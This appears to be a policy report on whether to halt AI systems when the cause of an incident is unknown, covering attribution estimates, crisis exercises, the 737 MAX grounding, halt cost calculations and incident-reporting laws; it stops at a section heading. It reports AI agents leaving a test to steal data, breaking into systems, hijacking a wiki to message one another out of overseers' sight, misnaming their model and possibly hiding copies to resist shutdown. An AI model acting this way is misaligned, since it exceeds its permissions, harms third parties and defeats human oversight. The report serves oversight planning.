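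Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, under each explanation, one clue doesn't make another more likely. This assumption can be wrong, because a forgotten script that logs in with a colleague's password could look like a theft and would also act at machine speed. If the likelihood of the rapid actions under a fault were therefore 0.5 instead of 0.01, the probability of a fault after two clues would be 19 percent instead of 0.5 percent. The example also leaves out attackers who use ordinary scripts and no AI, and a real calculation would need a column for them.

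The percentages depend on many doubtful inputs, so they are less useful than the comparison between clues. Based on that comparison, responders should call the provider before spending another hour measuring the intruder's speed.

### A first-hour statement

An hour after the outage, the company would probably have the first two clues and still be waiting for the provider. Its statement could read:

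> **Payment outage: first assessment, Saturday 10.40 p.m.**
>
> A person probably used an AI system to cause this outage (about 80 percent). There is about a 19 percent chance that an AI system caused it without anyone intending harm, and about a 1 percent chance that it was an ordinary fault. We have low confidence in this assessment because we have only our own logs, with eleven minutes missing, and we don't know how often AI systems cause such incidents by themselves. Provider records showing no human instruction would make it much more likely that an AI acted alone. A ransom demand would suggest that a person was responsible. Finding that one of our own scripts used the stolen password would make a fault more likely. We will update this assessment at midnight, or sooner if the provider replies.

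Eighty percent is on the border between "likely" and "very likely". "Likely" is safer here because the evidence is thin. The statement gives no word for the 19 percent. The directive's term would be "very unlikely", and an official who read that might stop preparing for a possibility with nearly a one in five chance.

An article in The Cipher Brief describes the seven-point scale as cumbersome and rarely suited to the phone calls and emails in which analysts often do their best work. Its author recalls debates about whether something was likely or very likely. Giving the number first would avoid some of those debates, and the engineer could read the whole statement over the phone in under a minute.

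The directive also requires analysts to explain how a new judgement differs from the last one. If the provider's records arrive at 11.30 and show no human instruction, analysts should say in their next statement that the probability that an AI acted alone has risen from 19 percent to about 90 percent because of those records. Otherwise officials may think the first assessment was a blunder, even though analysts had given the eventual answer about a one in five chance and named the evidence that would change their estimate.

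## Crisis exercises with an unknown attacker

An official who receives a first assessment like the one above still has to decide what to do. Researchers study such decisions with tabletop exercises, in which people play senior officials, hear about an invented crisis and discuss how to respond. Some designers name the attacker at the start to keep the discussion on responses. One of them wrote in The Cipher Brief that attribution is one of the easiest distractions. A few recent exercises have left the attacker's identity open.

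### RAND's Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour RAND exercise that began in the spring of 2025. The exercise is designed for ten to sixteen players, and each run had a different group. The players act as members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

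In the first turn, the players learn that a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later, after the government has confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

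In every run, the players discussed who was most likely to have launched the attack, and the answer changed what they wanted to do.

| Suspect | Response the players favoured | China's role in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to forestall China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
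| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads further | Necessary partner |

The players considered these responses incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to help lock down networks. If the committee blamed China for something an AI had done, it would antagonise a country whose help it needed, and if it blamed an AI for a Chinese attack, it might share details of its defences with China.

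Players also wanted a reliable way to find out who owned an AI agent and whether its attack was deliberate or accidental. If an agent belonged to a Chinese company but nobody in China had ordered the attack, none of the three responses would fully fit. The case would resemble the Hugging Face intrusion, but would involve two governments instead of two companies.

### What players would do before attribution

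The players identified some "no-regret" responses, which seemed worth taking whoever was responsible. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Isolating data centres is the closest of these to an emergency halt of AI systems. But if the cause turned out to be a faulty update, the businesses that depend on an isolated data centre might well regret the decision.

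In all four runs, players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or how to shut down only those. Private companies make and run most such machines, some of them abroad, so the government would need their cooperation at short notice. Some players wanted physical shutdown switches built into the machines, since an attacker might control the software. They also asked for estimates of the social and economic harm that emergency measures would do. Knowing the cause for certain would not have solved these problems.

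The players said that if they couldn't rule out further attacks, they would lean towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if it was disruptive.

### Cabinets in Germany, the Netherlands and France

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model offered the same capabilities with few safeguards, and the ministers lost their influence over FlowGPT's developer.

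The scenario attributed these attacks to criminals, so identifying a hidden attacker wasn't the main difficulty. The players still spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Nobody had agreed in advance when a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. The debate was about the pace and scale of the attacks, so faster attribution wouldn't have settled it.

The officials also had no trustworthy way to test FlowGPT, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. The developer had an interest in playing down the risk, and so did the government, which had publicly funded the company and would have to admit a failure if it took action against the company. Even a candid developer can be wrong at first, as Anthropic was about its own models' break-ins in 2026.

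The officials wanted thresholds agreed beforehand, independent experts who could evaluate a model, and regular information from developers. They thought governments could use public funding and contracts as leverage to get that information. National agencies also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first.

### How certainty about the attacker affected responses

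The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran three exercises with different degrees of certainty about the attacker. Experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played members of the US cabinet. At the end of each exercise, Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri asked the players whether the United States was at war. They published the results of the exercises in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* in September 2025.

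| Suspected attacker and target | Deaths | Evidence about the attacker | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: the power grid, in winter | A few, indirectly | Two security firms disagreed, and the National Security Agency had no answer yet | 6 of 10 |
| China: Chicago's drinking water | Tens | Intelligence agencies suspected a China-based group, with low confidence | 9 of 11 |
| Iran: the Hoover Dam | Thousands | Intelligence agencies blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard with high confidence | 8 of 9 |

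Harding and colleagues found that responses were slower and more tentative when players were less sure that a government was behind the attack. In the Russia game, one player thought they should be "willing to jump the gun" and blame Moscow publicly. Others wanted to wait, partly because they couldn't see how to convince their allies that using force was justified. Some wanted to be able to back down if the attacker turned out to be a criminal gang.

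The evidence was also weak in the China game, but the players worried about it less because China was blockading Taiwan at the time. The blockade gave China a motive, but it didn't show that China had poisoned the water, and somebody who wanted to frame China would probably have chosen a moment like that.

These games can't show how much of the hesitation came from uncertainty about the attacker, because the attack with the clearest evidence also killed the most people, and its suspect was the weakest of the three countries. Players in the Russia game also learned that cyber retaliation would take weeks to prepare, which gave them another reason to hesitate. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told The Record that people don't respond to cyber operations as they would to a physical threat. Harding and colleagues acknowledge the problem and want to run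 another 30 to 40 games that vary these conditions separately.

Players hesitated mostly over retaliation. They agreed that recovery at home came first, and they could begin that without naming anyone. An emergency halt is closer to recovery than to retaliation, so the CSIS results are only weak evidence that officials would delay a halt until they knew who was responsible.

The CSIS players rarely asked what the attacker had intended, and when the organisers raised the subject, most said it didn't matter. RAND's players did want to know whether an attack was an accident. This may be because CSIS had offered mainly hostile governments as suspects, while RAND's players were also considering a rogue AI.

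In later testimony to Congress, *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, Harding recommended that the United States publicly declare that it will assume destructive intent behind any cyberattack on critical infrastructure. This might deter a government planning an attack. But if an AI agent had damaged a power grid while pursuing some other task, the assumption would be false, and the United States might retaliate against a country that had not ordered an attack.

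### What the scenarios decide in advance

A scenario's writer chooses the true cause and when the players learn it. In Robot Insurgency, the culprit is always an AI, and the players always learn this after a week. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasised loss of control because the potential harm is so large. That is a reasonable way to choose a subject, but an exercise in which the culprit is always an AI can't show how often officials would wrongly suspect one. The players also don't experience waiting seven months for an answer, as the public did after WannaCry, or never getting one.

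The players also hear from the start that they are dealing with a cyberattack, whereas Cloudflare's engineers and the Spanish government spent much of their effort working out whether there had been an attack at all. None of the RAND, RAND Europe or CSIS scenarios has an ordinary fault as the true cause, so none tests whether players would halt AI systems when the real cause was a bad update. RAND's players had further reason to think of AI, because the organisers had invited many of them for their work on AI policy and the option of shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents came up in the first turn.

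RAND counted 50 participants across the four runs, 17 of them current or former government officials. Eleven of those 17 were in the last run, and the third run had only one. The findings are therefore largely the views of analysts, with one group made up entirely of officials. People in a group also influence each other, so statistically the exercise is closer to four observations than 50. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs.

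RAND mainly wanted to learn which questions players would ask and which capabilities they would find lacking, and small groups can be enough for that. When all four groups ask how to shut down particular machines and nobody knows, there is probably a real gap in the government's capabilities. The results are much weaker evidence of what a president's advisers would decide.

An exercise in April 2025 came closer to the uncertainty of a real incident. Its scenario, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and later added signs of foreign interference. Peter Huang, a participant, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover every possibility.

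### A better exercise

Organisers could use a scenario like the invented payment outage and give every group the same evidence from the first hour. Each group would decide what to halt, if anything. Since the true cause couldn't have influenced that decision, the organisers could assess how well it would have worked if the cause had been a fault, a person using AI or an AI acting alone. They would then randomly assign each group one of those causes for the second turn. Some groups would learn the cause quickly, while others would never be told. A few should first receive a confident but mistaken account from the AI's developer.

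Three causes and two arrival times make six versions. With five groups of twelve for each version, the organisers would need 30 groups and 360 players, and even then they would detect only large differences. Researchers have managed exercises on a similar scale. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame on nuclear stability with 580 players. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes another exercise in RAND's series, about an AI-generated virus, which had ten runs and 119 participants. Random assignment is also practical. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023, designed as a randomised trial, in which experienced national security staff had different amounts of information about a rival's use of AI.

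Exercises should also vary the size of the halt, because suspending one company's agent is a much smaller decision than suspending a model that hospitals use. They should vary the players too. On-call staff working on a Saturday let OpenAI's hacking test continue in June 2026, and an exercise for cabinet ministers reveals little about how such staff decide.

Organisers could borrow a scoring method from *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026), which proposes a tabletop exercise on online influence campaigns. The exercise would compare teams that begin by asking who is responsible with teams that use other methods, and count how often each team names a culprit too soon. An exercise on emergency halts should also count both the halts that groups order for ordinary faults and the harm that spreads while they wait, because counting only one would reward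 groups that always halt or groups that never do.

An AI could play the attacker. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of two congressional committees defended American transport networks against an AI agent playing the Chinese government. The agent moved its attacks to whatever the players had left exposed. The players knew whom they were facing, but organisers could hide the attacker's identity. An agent can also play the part in dozens of runs without tiring or telling colleagues who the attacker is.

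RAND is considering runs in which the players can analyse and attribute the attack quickly. Comparing these with runs where players have no such help would test the players' belief that they need attribution to choose a response. If both groups shut down much the same systems in the first turn, attribution probably matters more for diplomacy and retaliation than for deciding what to shut down.

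## Whether an emergency halt should wait for the cause

An hour into the hypothetical payment outage, the company has reported that a person using AI probably caused it, and the provider's records haven't arrived. Somebody has to decide whether to suspend the AI systems that might be involved. One option is to suspend them as soon as the harm passes an agreed level, such as a certain number of failed payments. The other is to wait until investigators show that an AI is responsible.

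### The case for acting on harm alone

Measuring harm is usually easier than identifying its cause. A payment company knows within minutes how many transactions are failing. But it took 44 days to get an outside account of what the agents that attacked Hugging Face had intended, and a halt that waited that long would have been pointless.

An agent can also do a lot of damage before anyone has time to discuss its motives. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that overseers must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the AI can take it. If they can't, the system should slow the AI down or hold back its outputs until they catch up. Operators could apply this rule before any harm occurs and without deciding whether the AI was misbehaving.

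Other industries have automatic stops that trigger regardless of the cause. Besides stock exchange circuit breakers, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites equipment that disconnects parts of an electricity grid when the frequency becomes abnormal, and systems that rapidly shut down a nuclear reactor when a safety reading goes out of range.

These precedents are weaker than they look. A reactor shutdown acts on the same machine that produced the alarming reading, so it usually deals with the danger whatever the cause. In the payment outage, the harm appears in one company's system, but the halt would act on AI models elsewhere that may be uninvolved. Only about one in twenty serious European telecom outages was malicious, so if a rule halted AI after every large outage, most halts would follow bad updates or broken hardware. Automatic protection can also spread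 a failure, as it did in Spain's 2025 blackout.

### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019, aviation regulators had to decide whether to ground a type of aircraft before they knew what was wrong with it. A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air had crashed on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion fell on MCAS, software that could adjust the plane's controls without a command from the pilots. On 7 November the FAA, the American aviation regulator, ordered airlines to revise their flight manuals so that pilots would know how to respond to MCAS. Boeing proposed a software fix in January, and the planes kept flying. Elwell (2019), then the FAA's acting head, gave this account of the response to Congress in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

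On Sunday 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. In the first 24 hours, little else was known except that the plane was two months old and the weather was calm, according to The Air Current's *China's aviation regulator orders grounding of 737 Max*. Ethiopian Airlines grounded its other MAX aircraft.

On Monday 11 March, China grounded the MAX 8. Its regulator pointed out that the two crashed planes were both newly delivered and had both crashed during takeoff (DW, *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes*, 2019). The FAA received preliminary flight data the same day, but the data weren't detailed enough to compare with the Lion Air crash. A later review by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, found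 that the FAA was also receiving information that suggested MCAS might not be involved. The FAA let the planes keep flying and sent other countries a list of what it had done since the first crash.

On Tuesday 12 March, an FAA engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk at more than 13 times the agency's guideline, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. An FAA official said it suggested a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days, The Independent reports. The engineer never finished the analysis, and managers didn't review it. But the FAA found no systemic problem in American airlines' safety data, and none of the pilots' reports it checked blamed MCAS, according to its statement in *Senate Hearing 116-353*. Britain still grounded the 737 MAX that day. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Boeing 737-8 "MAX" and Boeing 737-9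 "MAX" Limitation of Operations* (2019) calls this a precaution and cites outside reports that the crashes were similar.

On Wednesday 13 March, Canada grounded the plane because of satellite tracking data that Wingrove's *Canada Grounds Boeing 737 Max as FAA Loses One of Last Allies* (2019) describes as new but inconclusive. About 40 other countries had already acted, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. The FAA followed within hours. It now had more precise satellite data and evidence from the wreckage about how the crashed plane was configured just after takeoff. Investigators had not yet examined the flight recorders, and the FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites only "the possibility of a shared cause".

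Elwell later said that the United States and Canada were the first countries to ground the plane "with data", according to Roll Call's *FAA administrator defends decisions on Boeing 737 Max* (2019). Others thought the FAA had waited too long. Wallace's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation* reports the inspector general's finding that individual engineers had wanted to ground the plane while the investigation continued. The inspector general concluded that waiting for detailed data was normal for the FAA but that its procedures were outdated. HSToday reports that one recommendation was to document how the agency makes such urgent decisions.

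If the engineer's draft was right and the risk was the same every day, the chance of another crash was about 0.5 percent a day, or 1.4 percent over the three days the FAA waited. By 25 October 2019, when Indonesian investigators issued their final report on the Lion Air crash, the cumulative chance would have reached about two in three. The real risk was probably lower, since so many countries had stopped flying the plane. Even so, waiting for a full explanation would have been far too dangerous, though waiting a few days for better data added fairly little risk.

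*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in September 2020, blamed design flaws, faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, and management failures at Boeing and the FAA. The FAA recertified the plane that November, 20 months after grounding it.

The MAX grounding is a good precedent for acting before the cause is known, but it doesn't support ignoring the cause. Even China knew that the same type of plane had crashed twice. The American order was also fairly narrow, since the three US airlines flying the MAX had 72 of them (GeekWire, 2019) and had other planes too. Regulators could identify every MAX, and grounding them prevented another crash on takeoff. But people ordering a halt of an AI model may not know which model to stop or where all its copies are.

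### Objections to halting early

A halt does nothing about an ordinary fault, or about an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines. Responders who halt anyway cause all the disruption of a halt for no benefit. To avoid this, they need to know whether the halt would affect the system doing the harm, and they may be able to learn this without knowing who is to blame. For example, if a provider finds the intruder's commands in its logs, it knows that suspending the account should interrupt the attack, whoever ordered it.

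A broad halt could also switch off AI that defenders need. Hugging Face used a language model to reconstruct, in hours, the intrusion into its systems. Gruetzemacher discusses a proposal by Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, for an AI that would hunt down rogue AI, and a blanket halt would presumably stop that too. A halt could exempt defenders' AI, much as the FAA's order allowed permits for repair, storage and test flights without passengers. The exemption would need care, because the defender's own agent might have caused the incident, or might have been hijacked as Binance's tool was.

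A company can stop its own agents whenever it likes, but government officials need a legal power to order companies to stop theirs. The FAA relied on a statute that lets its head issue immediate orders after determining that there is an emergency related to air safety. He did not have to know the cause, and anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask an appeals court to review the order. A law on AI could work in the same way, though a court might still ask why officials thought a particular model was involved.

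The most serious objection is that responders might stop the wrong model. An agent may give another model's name, as many did in the decoy experiments, and suspending that model could disrupt thousands of businesses. Responders can reduce this risk by first disabling what they can identify for certain, such as the maintenance account or a network connection. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* recommends cutting off an AI's infrastructure, network access or credentials if an ordinary shutdown is impossible. A victim can take some of these steps on its own network without knowing which model is involved. But the people who want attribution first are right about suspending a model for all its customers, because that requires identifying the model.

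### The chance that a halt would work

The decision to halt should depend most on the probability that stopping these systems would stop the harm, which can be very different from the probability that an AI acted alone.

The calculation for the payment outage, after the first two clues, put the chance of an AI acting alone at 19 percent and of a human using AI at 80.5 percent. Stopping the AI interrupts the attack in either case if the halt reaches the system it runs on. Suppose the halt would reach every AI acting alone and half of those that people are directing. The chance that it works is then:

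0.19 + (0.5 × 0.805) = 0.5925, or about 59 percent

Suppose also that a successful halt would avert 20 units of harm, and that any halt causes 10 units of harm through lost business and disrupted services. The expected benefit is 0.5925 × 20, or about 11.9 units, which is more than 10, so responders should halt. If they counted only the 19 percent, the expected benefit would be 3.8 units and they would wrongly decide against halting.

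With these figures, a halt is worthwhile if its chance of working is above 50 percent. That threshold is the cost of the halt divided by the harm a successful halt would avert. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance the halt works | Expected benefit | Cost | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 59% | 11.9 | 10 | Yes |
| The halt is cheaper | 59% | 11.9 | 5 | Yes |
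| The halt is more expensive | 59% | 11.9 | 15 | No |
| It reaches three quarters of human-directed AI | 79% | 15.9 | 10 | Yes |
| It reaches a quarter of human-directed AI | 39% | 7.8 | 10 | No |
| It reaches only half of the AIs acting alone | 50% | 9.95 | 10 | No, but only just |

The last row is realistic because an AI acting alone could be an open-weight model or a company's internal prototype, as it was at OpenAI.

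New evidence about intent may greatly change the attribution without changing the decision to halt. Provider records showing no human instruction would raise the probability that an AI acted alone from 19 to 90 percent and the chance that the halt works from 59 to 94 percent, but responders would halt with or without those records. If they learned instead that the AI was running on the intruder's own machine, where the halt cannot reach it, the chance that the halt works would fall to almost zero, even though they would know no more about whether anyone intended the harm. The first question is therefore where the AI is running.

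Knowing whether a person is involved matters in one respect, because a person can switch to another model after the halt. If switching halved the harm the halt averts in human-directed cases, the expected benefit would drop to about 7.8 and the halt would no longer be worthwhile.

All these numbers are invented, and a single total also doesn't show who is harmed. A halt might protect a bank's customers but harm a hospital that relies on the same model.

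### What another day of evidence is worth

Responders can also wait a day before deciding. Suppose the provider will tell them tomorrow, with certainty, whether a halt would work. Halting now has an expected net benefit of about 1.9 units, which is the expected benefit of 11.9 minus the 10 they lose by halting. If they wait, there is a 59 percent chance that the provider says a halt would work, in which case they halt and gain 10 units, minus any harm done during the delay. Otherwise they don't halt, and avoid losing 10 units on a halt that wouldn't work.

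If the delay allows 2 units of harm, waiting is worth 0.5925 × 8, or about 4.7, which is better than halting now. If it allows 8 units, waiting is worth only about 1.2. The two choices are equal when the delay allows about 6.9 units, roughly 70% of the harm that an immediate halt could avert.

That is the most favourable case for waiting, because the provider might not reply or might be unsure. With only an even chance of an answer within the day, the break-even point falls to about 3.8 units. Waiting therefore makes much more sense for a slow theft than for a fast worm like Slammer.

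### Pausing in stages

Instead of ordering a full halt or doing nothing, responders could pause the suspected systems briefly and see whether the harm stops. Suppose a full halt lasts ten days and its 10 units of harm build up evenly, so the first day does 1 unit. If the original harm stops, responders continue the halt and gain 10 units overall. If it doesn't, they lift the pause after a day and lose 1. The expected value is about 5.5, which is better than ordering the full halt at once. It is also better than waiting a day if the delay would allow 2 units of harm.

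This advantage depends on the first day doing little damage. If a hospital has no backup, most of the damage could come in the first few hours. If the first day accounted for 8 of the 10 units, the pause would be worth only about 2.7, and waiting could be better. Operators can limit this damage by making sure essential services don't depend on an agent they may need to stop. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* makes this a requirement and adds that an AI that can no longer be shut down safely shouldn't resume safety-relevant work until that is fixed.

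Responders could also misread the result of a pause. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, for reasons that are still unclear. If someone had just paused an unrelated model, they might have concluded that it was the cause. An agent could also stop and resume later. If the harm returns when responders briefly lift the pause and stops when they reimpose it, they have stronger evidence that the paused model is the cause, but they could run this test only where a little more harm is tolerable.

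For the payment outage, a staged plan might look like this:

| What responders know | What they pause | When to change the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Payments are failing and one account is making rapid changes | That account and the connection to outside storage | Lift it if the account's owner explains the changes and the records agree |
| An AI agent is probably involved | The company's own agents, apart from those helping defenders | Lift it if a fault explains the outage; widen it if the harm continues |
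| The provider has identified the model and account | That account | Keep it narrow if a person directed the attack; widen it to similar uses of the model if the AI acted alone |
| Many organisations are suffering serious harm, with good evidence that one model is responsible | The model, for all customers except vetted defenders | Restore services gradually, starting with the most essential |

The cause becomes more important as the halt gets wider. Responders need only a symptom and an account name for the first pause. By the third pause, it matters whether a person was directing the model, because closing one account may be enough to stop a criminal, whereas a model that attacked without instructions might also attack while working for other customers. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts would fit near the top of the table.

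### What the published plans ask first

In a July 2025 RAND study, Somani and colleagues also favour quick, flexible containment measures. They recommend that developers set and rehearse escalation procedures, and that governments and developers first agree on what loss of control means and how to detect it. Their own definition covers cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI.

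People may struggle to agree on what counts as a "loss of control", so a halt that depends on somebody declaring one could start at very different times under different definitions. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, reviewed 130 works and found that some definitions included failures that already happen, while others covered only very advanced AI. It extracted 12 concrete scenarios to work from instead of a definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Apollo, combines emergency response with threat modelling, deployment rules and monitoring.

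The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven kinds of behaviour for analysts to look for, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. It also sets warning levels from 0 to 5. Responders could spot some of these behaviours early, but an agent working for a criminal would also take over machines without permission. The levels can be ambiguous too. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it caused measurable harm outside it, which is a feature of level 4.

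Gruetzemacher's plan has the most detail about what to shut down. It classifies incidents by severity and by whether they are accidental or adversarial. In accidental cases, AI systems get out of control without trying to, for instance by reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene, while in adversarial cases an AI deliberately undermines human control. For the mildest incidents, responders would disrupt at most one data centre. More serious ones could justify cutting networks or computing power, and the worst could justify shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could harm billions of people.

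For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset. For adversarial cases, officials would authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Otherwise, the AI might have hidden copies of itself that would restart once restrictions ended. The most severe step would require extremely high confidence, which Gruetzemacher concedes officials may not be able to reach quickly.

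Responders will often be unable to tell the two kinds apart in time. Anthropic took 41 days to revise its verdict on its own models' break-ins, even though it had the transcripts. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the plan, but says the response should still work when they work badly. That would be easier if responders used a resettable pause in both cases and kept it in place if they found signs that the AI was resisting.

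The plans by RAND and Gruetzemacher also assume an AI that nobody controls. In the payment outage, that describes the 19 percent. Officials who waited to rule out a human attacker before using such a plan would repeat the mistake in the calculation that gave 3.8. Planners could avoid this by covering any emergency in which stopping an AI might stop the harm. Some already use broader categories. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness, treats loss of control as one of three threats to prepare for. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, epidemics and cyberattacks, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

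## Reporting deadlines and investigating bodies

Officials can't decide whether to order a halt if nobody tells them about the incident. Several laws now require companies to report serious incidents within hours or days. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws with ordinary break-ins or mass casualties in mind, so an AI agent's attack on strangers during a test can easily fall outside them.

### Who has to report, and when

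| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national regulators | Learning of a serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, usually 15 otherwise | Applies, but most high-risk rules don't yet |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed it, to the EU's AI Office | Learning that their model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, but backed by a legal duty to report |
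| EU NIS2 directive | Organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, to national cybersecurity authorities | Learning of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller notice, a further month for a final report | Applies through national laws |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
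| SEC disclosure rule | Companies with publicly traded shares, to investors | Deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material | 4 business days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest AI models, to a new state office | Determining, or having reason to believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
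| US critical-infrastructure rule | Operators of critical infrastructure, to the cybersecurity agency CISA | Reasonably believing that a serious cyber incident has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom | Starts when CISA's final rule takes effect |

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may cover few systems until December 2027 because an amendment postponed the high-risk requirements. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm COBALT. The requirements will start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and border control, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 also forbids providers who are investigating an incident from altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until they have told the authorities. Providers should still be able to pause an agent and keep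 a copy.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report instead under Article 55, which requires them to do so "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code of practice sets the deadline in days. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the code also covers incidents that a model is reasonably suspected of having caused, so a company can't wait for proof before reporting.

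Congress passed the law behind the critical-infrastructure rule in 2022 but left the details to CISA. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it and then set a target of May 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Most of these reports contain little about the cause. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model. The SEC requires companies to report how an incident affects the business, but not who was behind it. But under NIS2, an organisation must say in its 24-hour warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and must give the likely root cause in its final report. The 24-hour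 question doesn't fit well when an AI agent attacks without being told to, though a victim who saw only a break-in would presumably answer yes.

### The July intrusion against three clocks

The next table applies three of these rules to the Hugging Face intrusion as if each had covered it, which is doubtful in every case. It again assumes that Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 13 July.

| Rule and company | Clock starts | Report due | When the company told the public |
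|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Hugging Face | 13 July | 14 July for the warning, 16 July for the notice, 16 August for the final report | 16 July |
| EU code of practice, OpenAI | 20 July | 25 July | 21 July |
| SB 53, OpenAI | 20 July | 4 August | 21 July |

OpenAI would have met both of its deadlines with days to spare. The match with Hugging Face's evidence came on 20 July, nine days after the first theft of data on 11 July. A 15-day deadline starting from the match would have allowed a report as late as 24 days after the theft. A one-day deadline would have reduced that to ten days, but no deadline that starts when a company learns of its own model's role could have reduced it below nine. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, so even a one-hour deadline would have made almost no difference there.

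Such a deadline may even reward a company for not looking, because the time limit then never starts to run. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out the obvious weakness of a system that relies on the provider to notice first. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't tell whether it was prompt.

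The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is worded a little better, because the 72 hours can start once a developer knows enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if it hasn't drawn that conclusion. A regulator might argue that OpenAI had those facts on 17 July, when it knew that its agents had taken over a server and Hugging Face had described an attack by AI agents. The report would then have been due on 20 July, the day the companies connected the two events anyway.

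A reporting deadline could also run from an agent's behaviour, before anyone knows of harm. If OpenAI had had five days from the alert on 27 June to report that agents had gone outside a test, its report would have been due on 2 July, nine days before the first theft. The agency might then have asked why the test was still running. But regulators would also receive many reports of trivial misbehaviour, and they could easily have assumed this one was trivial too.

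Reporting deadlines can also start with the victim, who knows about the harm before knowing its cause. NIS2's 72-hour notice must include any available indicators of compromise. Hugging Face eventually found the hostname of OpenAI's package server. If it had the hostname by 16 July, an agency could have called OpenAI four days before the match, though this would have required someone at the agency to read the notice quickly and make the call.

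### Why California received no report

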